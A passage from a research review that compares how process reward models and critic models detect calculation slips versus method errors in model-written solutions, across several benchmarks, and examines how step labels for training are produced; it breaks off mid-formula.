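*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests PRMs on planted errors, but none of its nine error classes isolates computational slips. GPT-4o made the errors by altering correct solutions from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions with a label for each step. The resulting 6,216 cases average 13.4 steps. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the changes.

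The researchers tested 25 models, including PRMs and general models prompted as critics. They scored each model by a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. Random guessing scores about 50. The table lists eight of the nine classes in order of how early the first error appears; the ninth contains only correct solutions. Its critic models are four proprietary models from OpenAI and Google.

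| Class | What is wrong with the step | Average position of first error | PRMs | Critic models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular logic | Returns to an earlier step | 4.9 | 52.9 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Prerequisite | Leaves out a necessary condition | 6.2 | 54.4 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Domain consistency | Uses a theory that is valid elsewhere but not here | 6.8 | 56.3 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| Redundancy | Is unnecessary | 7.8 | 50.5 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
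| Empirical soundness | Contradicts an established truth | 8.0 | 61.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Deception | Looks right but contains a subtle change | 8.3 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| Step consistency | Contradicts another step | 9.1 | 58.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Confidence | Is false but stated with great confidence | 11.4 | 64.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |

Errors of domain consistency are close to method errors, and a missing prerequisite is often a setup error. A wrong sum could fit several categories. It contradicts an established truth, as a false theorem does, but by the definitions it could also count as a subtle change or a confident falsehood. The scores therefore can't show whether PRMs catch slips more often than wrong methods. Redundant steps are neither kind of error, since they don't make the solution wrong.

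Even comparisons between these classes are uncertain, because their errors appear at different points in the solution. Song and colleagues found that PRMs gradually got better at detecting errors that came later. Apart from redundancy, the PRMs' scores were roughly higher for classes whose errors came later, from circular logic (lowest) to confident falsehoods (highest). Position may therefore explain part of their trouble with missing prerequisites. It is a less convincing explanation for the critic models, which also scored lowest on missing prerequisites even though their performance was stable across positions. The human evaluators scored about as well on this class as on most of the others.

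Models also fail in different ways that the combined score does not show. One PRM, ReasonEval-7B, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 82.9% of correct steps and flagged 58.2% of wrong ones.

*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) is another test for PRMs, organised by pattern of reasoning. A solver can make a slip or choose a wrong method while following the same pattern, so comparing results across patterns doesn't separate the two kinds of error either.

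### A test with models from 2025

In a newer test, more capable models were weak at catching small slips. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems with images, then asked 20 models to choose between the original solution and the altered one. The errors were logical fallacies, such as a circular argument or an unsupported inference; "incidental mistakes", such as a misspelling, a miscopied symbol or an inconsistent unit; and misread images.

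| Model | Right choice, logical fallacy | Right choice, incidental mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5, without thinking | 97.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 70.2% |
| GLM-4.5V, with thinking | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| GLM-4.5V, without thinking | 96.6% | 68.3% |

All 20 models did worse on incidental mistakes than on fallacies, two of them by less than a percentage point. The gaps are larger than they look, because a model that sees no difference between two solutions will still choose the right one about half the time. If it notices a share d of the errors and guesses on the rest, its accuracy A will be

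A = d + (1 − d)/2, so d = 2A − 1.

On this assumption, GPT-5 with thinking noticed about 64% of the incidental mistakes and 95% of the fallacies.

Extra reasoning helped GLM-4.5V far more with incidental mistakes than with fallacies. This fits the prediction that a model that rechecks each line will improve first on slips, although its score on fallacies had little room to rise. GPT-5 gained only two points on incidental mistakes, so reasoning time alone doesn't guarantee careful reading. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from mid-2025, and the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

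The incidental mistakes don't include wrong sums as such, and some, like misspellings, may not matter to a judge looking for sound mathematics. Chen and colleagues also kept the final answer correct in every altered solution, so a model couldn't find the error by solving the problem and comparing answers, while Li and colleagues made every planted error change the answer. This difference may partly explain why GPT-4 caught contradictory steps so well in Li's test, while newer models often overlooked miscopied symbols and similar mistakes in Chen's.

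### Errors written by models and by students

Planted errors may also differ from natural errors in how predictable they are. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models graded real exam answers and artificial ones. The real set was 224 answers by high-school students to 14 problems on subjects such as derivatives and conic sections. For each answer, a language model playing a student wrote a solution to the same problem. The models writing these solutions ranged in ability, and human experts marked both sets in the same way. The errors in the artificial answers weren't planted, because the models wrote whole solutions rather than inserting an error into a correct one.

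Four judge models then graded the solutions using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the model's mark and the expert's) and how often the model was off by two marks or more.

| Judge model | Mean squared error, synthetic | Mean squared error, students | Two or more marks out, synthetic | Two or more marks out, students |
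|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge was more accurate on the synthetic solutions than on the students' solutions, though DeepSeek-V3.2 was poor on both. Ambiguous marking can't explain why the models did badly on the students' work, because when a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, the two human marks were identical in 82% of cases and never differed by two or more.

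Mao and colleagues offer an explanation. They used a language model to turn each faulty passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. The synthetic errors varied along only a few dimensions, whereas the students' errors were much more scattered. A judge that has learned the usual ways models go wrong may therefore recognise most synthetic errors but miss the less familiar ones that students make.

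The researchers also measured how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, could predict the next step of a faulty passage. Given the passage up to a certain point, the model assigned a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They recorded the highest probability it gave to any token in the step that actually followed. This averaged about 0.33 for synthetic reasoning and 0.11 for students' reasoning, so the students' steps were harder for the model to predict. Rewriting the surface style of the solutions didn't close the grading gap.

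The measure of surprise is affected by step length, because a longer step contains more tokens and so has more chances to include one that the model considered likely. If students wrote shorter steps, their scores would be lower even if their reasoning was no more unusual. A second measure, perplexity, gave a result in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible. The researchers also used software to convert the students' handwriting to text and then corrected it, and any remaining mistakes could make those answers harder to grade.

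The study measures marks, so it doesn't show whether a judge found a particular error. In 26 of the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two marks, the disagreement was mainly over the severity of an error. The model often gave follow-through credit after a calculation error when the marking scheme allowed none, so it could have detected the slip and still given the wrong mark. In another 20 cases, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition.

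These results suggest that tests with synthetic errors will overstate how well models grade students. They don't show whether using synthetic errors also changes the gap between slips and method errors. The problem is smaller for someone checking the work of AI systems, where the natural errors are the ones models make. Errors that models make while trying to solve a problem may still differ from errors they write on request, which is why He and colleagues and Sun and colleagues collected the former.

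### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would plant slips and method errors at the same positions, with the same effect on the answer, and make them equally conspicuous. The shirt problem offers an almost ideal pair. One solution could contain the slip 80 / 0.8 = 96, and the other the method error 80 × 1.2 = 96. Both errors are in the first step and give $96. If the problem then asks for the price of three shirts, both solutions continue with 3 × 96 = 288. Because the solutions differ only in the faulty line, any difference in detection must come from that line. A checker that solves the problem itself, or puts the answer back into it, has the same chance of rejecting either version.

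Position may matter less for some checkers than for others. Li and colleagues placed calculation errors at each step of eight-step solutions and found that position had little effect on how often models noticed them. The length of the solution made little difference either. But they tested only calculation errors, and the PRMs in Song and colleagues' test did better on later errors. Researchers should therefore match the positions of planted errors unless they have shown that position doesn't affect the checkers and types of error they are comparing.

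The steps after a planted error can also affect whether a checker finds it. Li and colleagues found that models were better at detecting and correcting errors when the solution stopped at the wrong step. They suggest that the remaining steps confuse the models. In a full solution, a planted misreading should affect every step that uses the misread quantity, as a natural one usually would. If some of those steps use the correct value, the checker may find the contradiction without having to check the setup.

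The hardest condition to meet is making the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Researchers could match features such as how far the result is from the right one, whether the units make sense, and whether the line looks different from its neighbours. They shouldn't match errors by how often the checkers under test detect them, because this would remove the difference they want to measure. Some differences in visibility are also part of what the test is studying. If wrong methods usually come with an explanation in words and wrong sums don't, removing every explanation would make the errors more alike but less realistic. Researchers could run the test with and without the explanations to see how much they affect detection.

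The test should also include correct solutions, so that researchers can count false alarms. The model that plants the errors should rewrite these solutions in the same style without changing their meaning. Otherwise, a checker could score well just by recognising the model's style.

Matched pairs also give a more precise result than two unrelated sets of errors. Suppose a checker reads both versions of 200 solutions. It finds both errors in 120 pairs, only the slip in 30, only the method error in 20 and neither in 30. Its detection rate is 75% for slips and 70% for method errors, a difference of 5 points. The standard error of that difference is

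√(30 + 20 − (30 − 20)²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

With unrelated sets of 200 slips and 200 method errors, the same detection rates would give a standard error of about 4.5 points. Even with pairing, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +12 points, so 200 pairs aren't enough to establish a gap this small.

Some errors can't be naturally paired with an equally visible slip. When a doctor forgets to adjust a kidney patient's dose, for instance, the reasoning contains no faulty line that a slip could replace. A test that used only well-matched pairs would therefore leave out many omissions.

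## Expert-labelled errors in the reasoning models produce themselves

The errors models make on their own have no labels marking where they occur, so to test checkers on them, researchers have experts read the solutions and mark where they go wrong. Two such studies report results by error type, and their findings seem to conflict. Most checkers did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors in the long reasoning chains that He and colleagues collected. But critic models on average missed computational errors most often on the science and logic problems that Sun and colleagues collected.

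### What expert labels leave out

Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more when they disagreed. The researchers dropped a solution if no three experts agreed on the first wrong step, and discarded about 30% in all. Sun and colleagues had three annotators read each solution. When the annotators disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could defend or change their answers over two rounds. The researchers dropped about 15% of the solutions.

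The discarded solutions probably contained many of the subtlest errors. Among the Omni-MATH competition problems that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the correct solutions but only 48% of the wrong ones.

Both teams also removed solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error that the annotators could find. Zheng and colleagues say this happened in fewer than 1% of cases. The experts must have missed an error in each of these solutions. When the final answer is right, a missed error goes undetected, so the solution stays in the set as a correct one, and a model that finds the error is marked as raising a false alarm. If experts miss wrong methods more often than slips, as people did in most experiments, sets like these will undercount method errors and keep the ones that people find easiest to see.

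Zheng and colleagues' set does not label errors by type, but in one case a critic model caught a method error by calculation. The problem asks for an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solver, a small Qwen model, correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but then applies the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets 28° instead of 152°. The output of the critic, QwQ-32B-Preview, expressed uncertainty about the rule, then tested it with θ = 30° and found that the two sides had opposite signs. A checker may therefore be able to catch a method error without remembering the relevant rule, if it has time to test the rule on an easy case.

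### Which errors the models made

The mix of errors depends heavily on the subject. In mathematics, He and colleagues found that reasoning errors made up 25.3% of the total, misunderstandings 15.7% and calculation errors 15.4%. In programming, reasoning errors were again the most common (21.5%), followed by errors of form, such as wrong symbols or bad formatting (16.7%). In general reasoning puzzles, reasoning errors made up 43% of the total.

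Sun and colleagues found even larger differences between subjects. The table gives each type's share of first errors. A small remainder fell into none of the four categories.

| Subject | Knowledge | Factual | Computational | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 13.0% | 9.7% | 46.5% | 28.6% |
| Physics | 19.6% | 12.3% | 18.4% | 44.1% |
| Biology | 43.5% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 26.2% |
| Computer science | 27.1% | 21.1% | 3.0% | 39.2% |
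| Five kinds of logic problem | 0–5.5% | 0.5–13.3% | 0–6.9% | 80.7–94.5% |

The percentages work out to about 148 computational errors in the whole set, including 86 in chemistry and 33 in physics. There were about 207 knowledge errors, and biology had the most, with 83. Any difference between the two error types may therefore partly reflect differences between chemistry and biology.

In some fields, calculation slips persist even as solvers improve. DeepSeek-R1's share of calculation errors was only 3.1%, but most of the wrong answers that experts read for *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, were calculation slips.

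### Checking long reasoning chains

DeltaBench, a dataset by He and colleagues, contains 1,236 reasoning chains by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in the natural sciences and 147 in general reasoning. The researchers used automatic checks to pick chains that probably contained an error, then had people with master's degrees or doctorates annotate them at about $15 per chain.

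The average chain is 4,418 tokens long. Marking every step would have been too much work, so the researchers had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task. The average chain has 16 sections.

GPT-4-turbo did best. Averaged over the chains, it found 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. Models trained to reason at length had no advantage. OpenAI's o1-preview had an F1 of 27%, compared with 38% for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. Some of these models failed for reasons unrelated to spotting errors. Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output often answered the original question instead of criticising the solution, and o1-preview tended to assume a chain was correct.

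He and colleagues compared results on the five most common types of error. DeepSeek-V3's scores on calculation and strategy errors differed by 13 points, and most other checkers showed a gap in the same direction. One PRM built on Llama 3.1 scored 22% on calculation errors and much lower on the other four types. None of the checkers is newer than early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

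The calculation category is also broad, covering numerical errors, misused formulas, mishandled variables and wrong units. Mistaking the perimeter of a doorway for its area could fall into this category. Some of the errors the checkers caught so well may therefore have been method errors, but He and colleagues don't give separate results for the four types.

Critic models scored highest on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and much lower on chains of 4,000 to 7,000. Process reward models (PRMs) scored lower overall, but their scores varied less with chain length. He et al. suggest this is because PRMs judge one section at a time, while a critic model takes in the whole chain at once.

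Some of this decline could happen even if critic models checked each section equally well in long and short chains. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 5% of correct sections, and each chain contains one wrong section. On average, it will raise about 0.35 false alarms in a chain of 8 sections and 1.55 in a chain of 32. Its F1 falls although it finds the real error just as often. Harder problems also tend to produce longer chains. If wrong setups are harder to detect far from the problem statement, the decline should be steeper for setup errors than for slips, but He and colleagues report results by chain length and by error type only separately.

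How the PRMs compared with the critic models depended on the cut-off used to flag sections. With the usual cut-off, the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 of 29%. With an alternative, it had 46%, higher than GPT-4-turbo's 41%. He and colleagues think the alternative overstates the PRMs' performance because it forces them to flag a fixed share of sections. The published figures are also hard to reconcile with their description of this cut-off. Flagging the lowest-scoring 5% of sections would mark fewer than one section per chain, which is too few to find the reported 74% of wrong sections with a precision of 40%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave its lowest score to a wrong section in 49% of chains, a measure that is easier to interpret because it needs no cut-off.

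### Science and logic problems

Sun and colleagues published the most useful breakdown, because they report early flags and misses separately for each type of error. The checker located the remaining errors exactly. The table shows averages for the four best PRMs and the four best critic models.

| First error | PRMs: flagged too early | PRMs: missed | PRMs: located | Critics: flagged too early | Critics: missed | Critics: located |
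|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14.1% | 67.2% | 18.7% | 23.8% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| Factual | 21.7% | 51.2% | 27.1% | 23.8% | 22.1% | 54.1% |
| Computational | 22.3% | 54.7% | 23.0% | 27.9% | 36.3% | 35.8% |
| Logical | 23.8% | 50.5% | 25.7% | 30.0% | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| Other | 32.2% | 46.8% | 21.0% | 31.7% | 33.1% | 35.2% |

If only misses count as failures, the PRMs look much better at computational errors than at knowledge errors, by 12.5 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 4.3 points when they must locate the exact step, because they more often flagged an earlier, correct step in solutions with a computational error. The critic models do better on knowledge errors, by 7.4 points when only misses count and by 11.5 points when they must locate the exact step.

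The averages hide differences between the critic models. (Kimi K2 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.)

| Critic model | Missed, knowledge | Missed, computational | Located, knowledge | Located, computational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 43.2% | 50.2% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 36.2% | 54.7% | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9% | 28.4% | 48.7% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.9% | 18.9% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

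GPT-5.5 missed computational errors almost three times as often as knowledge errors, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 missed knowledge errors more often than computational ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either result. If the solutions are independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 18 to 37 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 to 21 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage on computational errors disappears when the measure is exact localisation. It flagged a correct step too early in 31.8% of the solutions with a computational error and in 20.3% of those with a knowledge error. To keep these early flags from holding down the miss rate, the misses can be divided by the solutions in which the checker got as far as the error:

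miss rate once reached = missed / (100% − flagged too early).

By this measure, DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 28% of the computational errors it reached and 39% of the knowledge errors, while GPT-5.5 missed 66% and 24% respectively. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems better at recognising computational errors than knowledge errors, but its false alarms cancel the benefit for anyone who needs to locate the error.

Three of the four PRMs located more computational errors than knowledge errors. The fourth, VersaPRM, located 21.7% of the knowledge errors and 12.8% of the computational ones. Its developers trained it on subjects beyond mathematics, which may explain the difference.

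### Is it the error or the subject?

Most of the computational errors come from chemistry and physics, and the checkers might simply be worse at those subjects. GPT-5.5 located the first error in 30.8% of the wrong chemistry solutions, compared with 37.2% in biology and 49.2% in computer science.

By a rough calculation, if GPT-5.5 had been equally good at locating every type of error within each subject, it would have located about 41% of the knowledge errors and 36% of the computational ones, given how the errors were spread across subjects. The actual gap was 28 points rather than 5, so most of it must come from differences within subjects. The same is true of Kimi K2, which had an expected gap of 4 points and an actual gap of 16. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the spread across subjects accounts for nearly all of the 3-point gap.

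This doesn't rule out other differences between the solutions. Chemistry problems that need a long calculation may be harder to check in every respect than those that ask about a reaction. A researcher could separate the effect of the error type from the effect of the problem by comparing slips and wrong methods in solutions to the same problems.

### What extended reasoning changes

Sun and colleagues obtained these results with extended reasoning turned off, which could have caused GPT-5.5's weakness with sums. They also ran seven models with extended reasoning on, but report those results only by subject, not by type of error, even in the appendix.

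Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average F1 over the nine subjects from 50.1 to 58.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained less than a point and DeepSeek-V3.2 just over one. The gains by subject are weak evidence about which types of error extra reasoning helps detect. If it mainly helps checkers redo calculations, the gains should be largest in chemistry and physics.

| Subject | Gain in F1, GPT-5.5 | Average gain, four Qwen3 models |
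|---|---|---|
| Physics | 14.5 | 13.0 |
| Chemistry | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Computer science | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| Biology | 10.8 | 2.9 |

The Qwen3 models fit this prediction fairly well, apart from their large gain in computer science, where only 3% of the errors were computational. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit it, since it gained more in biology than in chemistry. F1 also includes accuracy on correct solutions, so a model could gain in chemistry by raising fewer false alarms. It is still unknown whether GPT-5.5 would miss so many computational errors with its reasoning on. This matters because developers who rely on a model to check difficult work would normally turn reasoning on.

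### Proofs by stronger models

Olympiad problems involve little routine arithmetic, so checking a solution mostly means judging whether one statement follows from another. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions with extended reasoning on. Over three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as a request for a proof, so a checker can't just compare the final answer with a known one.

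Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error or used a result that the solver hadn't properly justified. By this strict standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Several checkers that do well on Zheng and colleagues' problems did badly here. The table compares their F1 scores on three sets for locating the first error, using Zheng and colleagues' definition of F1.

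| Checker | Zheng and colleagues, mathematics | Sun and colleagues, science and logic | Pandit and colleagues, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6 | 22.3 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the competition problems, the highest of the 29 checkers. The weaker checkers failed because they accepted almost every step, right or wrong.

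Pandit and colleagues don't break down their main results by type of error, but they describe two errors that ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B failed to catch. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases but dealt with only one. Checking the algebra wouldn't reveal either error. As with the √n argument that several undergraduates accepted, the reader has to ask whether the conclusion follows. Pandit and colleagues call this a recurring theme, but two chosen examples can't show how often checkers miss such gaps compared with slips.

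On these problems, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the F1 for judging individual steps from 61 to 75 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and from 60 to 71 for the smaller gpt-oss-20B. The problems contain so little arithmetic that redoing sums is unlikely to account for much of the improvement, so extra reasoning can evidently help a checker judge inferences as well.

By contrast, a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking is a sequential task, so one careful reading works better than many quick ones. Voting would also fail to help if the model kept missing the same errors. For example, if it caught half of the errors 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, a majority of 15 votes would catch about 95% of the easier half and 5% of the harder half. The overall rate would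 stay at 50%, because the gain on the easier errors would be offset by the loss on the harder ones.

They also found that the share of steps a model judged correctly in its own solutions was usually higher than the share it got right. They take this as a hopeful sign that a checker needn't be as capable as the solver, but a checker can match the solving rate without catching any errors. If 60% of the steps in a solution are right, a checker that accepts every step will judge 60% of them correctly. A model that scores a little higher than its own solving rate may therefore have caught very few errors.

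### When a model checks its own solutions

DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, at 36%, of the three models that were weaker at criticising their own chains in He and colleagues' study. Shared misconceptions may have caused this, but DeepSeek-R1's errors may also have been harder for anyone to find, which is plausible because it made so few calculation errors.

In Pandit and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, so at least part of the difficulty lay in the errors themselves rather than in a particular weakness at detecting its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself.

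Gemini 2.5 Pro may also apply a looser standard to its own solutions. It accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. A model that applies a stricter standard to other models' solutions will catch more of their errors but also flag more of their correct steps. To measure a real blind spot, researchers would need to compare several checkers on the same solutions and analyze wrong and correct steps separately.

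Even more capable models seem to have trouble judging their own reasoning. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, some of the best critic models were worse at judging their own reasoning than that of other models. Only two models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better on their own.

These comparisons pool all types of error. If solvers accept their own wrong plans because they check the work against the plan, a model's disadvantage in checking its own solutions should be larger for setup and method errors than for slips. The chains from He and colleagues have the labels needed to test this, but splitting them by solver, checker and error type would leave few errors in some groups.

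### Why the two breakdowns disagree

The results of He and colleagues and Sun and colleagues differ less than they appear to, because the two studies compare different kinds of error. He and colleagues' clearest gap is between calculation and strategy errors. Sun and colleagues' clearest gap is between computational and knowledge errors, and a knowledge error, such as a false fact about chemistry, is different from a bad plan. Sun and colleagues have no category for strategy, and their logical errors include both poor approaches and bad inferences.

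The calculation categories also differ. Sun and colleagues count only miscalculations, while He and colleagues also include misused formulas and wrong units. In the tests with planted errors, GPT-4 rejected nearly all solutions with a confused formula or a wrong unit conversion, but only about two thirds of those with a wrong sum. If the same held for errors models make themselves, including formulas and units in the calculation category would make checkers look better at catching miscalculations than they are.

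He and colleagues don't explain how they assigned false alarms to error types, and their method could itself produce a gap in F1 between types. Suppose a checker finds half of 100 calculation errors and half of 50 strategy errors, and raises 100 false alarms. If all the false alarms count against each type, its precision is 50/150 for calculation errors and 25/125 for strategy errors. The F1 scores are then 40% and 29%, an 11-point gap, although the checker finds both types equally well. DeepSeek-V3's gap of 13 points isn't much larger. Whether this happened depends on how He and colleagues calculated the scores and how common strategy errors were in their chains.

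False alarms also have different consequences in the two tests. Sun and colleagues' checkers name only one step, so an early false alarm makes them miss the real error. He and colleagues' critic models can list several sections, so a false alarm lowers their precision, but they can still find the real error later in the chain.

Strategy errors may also be harder to locate in a long chain than a wrong sum, because a poor strategy can run through several sections. An annotator and a checker may reasonably disagree about where it became an error, and a checker that detects the bad strategy but flags the section after the one the annotator marked would get no credit. When models try an approach, abandon it and start another, it is also less clear whether the first attempt was a mistake or a sensible experiment.

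Long chains may make slips easier to find because the solvers often went back over their work. About two thirds of these reflections were useless, but a successful one identifies an earlier line as wrong and gives the right result. When it corrects a sum, this would help a checker find the original slip without redoing the calculation. Sun and colleagues' solutions average 13.7 short steps and probably contain fewer such clues. Neither study tested this, but a researcher could cut each chain off just after the error and see whether the checkers miss more slips.

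The choice of checker may matter as much as any of this. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 read essentially the same solutions, with the same labels and scoring, but had opposite weaknesses. A study that tested only one of them would have reached a different conclusion about which kind of error is harder to catch. The checkers used by He and colleagues were older and mostly weaker, and many may have caught only the obvious errors of each type.

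The errors left in a solution depend on how well the solver checks its own work. Suppose a solver makes 100 slips, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and a checker catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. If the solver corrects none, the checker catches 78. If the solver fixes 75 of the obvious slips and none of the subtle ones, 25 remain, and the checker catches about 10 or 11 of them. Its detection rate for slips drops from 78% to 42%, although neither the checker nor the kind of error has changed. The same can happen with method errors, so a stronger solver could widen, close or reverse the gap in detection rates between slips and method errors, depending on which errors it learns to correct.

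## What process supervision teaches step checkers to notice

A process reward model (PRM) learns what counts as an error from the labels on its training steps. If those labels don't mark slips that solvers often correct, or true statements that don't advance the solution, the PRM is unlikely to learn to flag them. Developers have taken step labels from people, sampled continuations, other models and proof-checking software, and each source mislabels different steps.

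### What human labellers marked

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a grade-school problem, its reference solution and a model's attempt, and had them mark the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it.

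The definition covers both computational slips and setup or method errors. The line 80 / 0.8 = 110 is incorrect arithmetic. The arithmetic in 80 × 1.2 = 96 is correct, but a solver who takes 96 as the original price has to undo that step.

A wrong method can take two lines to cause an error. Suppose a student using a wrong method first writes that 20% of $80 is $16, and then that 80 + 16 = 96. After the first line, the student could still ignore the $16, so the major mistake is the addition. Labeling the addition as the mistake teaches a PRM to flag the line where a bad plan causes an error, which may come after the line where the solver chose the plan.

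Uesato and colleagues labelled every step before the major mistake "correct", and the mistake and everything after it "incorrect". Each label therefore describes the whole solution so far rather than a single step. After they removed about 20% of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed too often, they had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. *AutoPRM* (2024) used the same labelling rule to train the PRMs it compared with its own method.

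In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected far more labels on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps included subtly misleading ones and poor suggestions that were still technically valid.

The line about the $16 could reasonably get a neutral label. Researchers can later count neutral steps as right or wrong. If they count them as right, the PRM learns to accept a poor strategy as long as each statement is true. Under the labelling instructions, a step should also contain only computations that are easy to verify. Labellers who followed this closely would have been wary of a long multiplication done in one line, even if the result was right.

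Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM only on the steps up to and including the first error, which changes how much each error contributes to training. Suppose one ten-step solution has a setup error in step 2, and another has a slip in step 9. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, the setup error produces nine "incorrect" labels and the slip produces two. Under Lightman and colleagues' rule, each error produces one. If setup errors tend to come early, Uesato and colleagues' rule gives them more weight, but mostly by labelling valid steps as wrong.

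Those extra labels could help or hurt. The step 3 × 96 = 288 is wrong in a solution to the shirt problem but would be right if the shirts cost $96. To predict both labels, a PRM must relate the step to the problem statement or to an earlier error, which it also needs to do to find a wrong setup. But if a PRM fails to make that connection, the labels on correct arithmetic will appear inconsistent. Neither team tested which effect is larger.

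Lightman and colleagues tested their process reward model (PRM) by having it choose the best of many solutions to each problem. Its choice had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two models' training sets weren't comparable, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which they used the large PRM to label the same solutions for training several small models. Training on step labels again worked better than training on outcomes. These results show that step labels help a model choose between solutions, but not which kinds of error it learned to find.

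The choice of solutions to label also matters. Labellers mostly saw wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM had rated highly, because these were sure to contain an error it had missed. In the smaller experiment, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. However, it leaves the dataset with fewer solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Labels from sampled continuations

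Human labels are expensive, so many developers compute labels from rollouts instead. They give a model the solution up to step t, sample K continuations, and count how many reach the correct answer:

V(t) = (continuations from step t that reach the correct answer) / K.

V(t) estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that point. A common way to turn this estimate into a label is to mark a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

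Suppose a problem asks for the original price of the $80 shirt and then for the price of three of those shirts. The table shows invented results for four solutions with K = 8.

| Solution | Successes after step 1 | Successes after step 2 | Label for step 1 | Label for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 0.8 = 100, then 3 × 100 = 300 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | correct | correct |
| 80 / 0.8 = 110, then 3 × 110 = 330 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | correct | wrong |
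| 80 × 1.2 = 96, then 3 × 96 = 288 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | wrong | wrong |
| 80 + 20 = 100, then 3 × 100 = 300 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | correct | correct |

In the second solution, five continuations corrected the slip by redoing the division, so the slip is labelled "correct" and the valid multiplication after it is labelled "wrong". In the third, every continuation kept the faulty setup. The setup error is correctly labelled "wrong", but so is the valid multiplication after it. The last student misread 20% as $20, which happens to give the right price, so the labels don't show the error at all.

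Requiring four successes instead of one wouldn't change any of these labels. Requiring six would catch the slip, but would also reject many correct steps in hard problems, where the model often fails even from a good start. If the model has a probability p of succeeding from a given step, the chance of at least one success is

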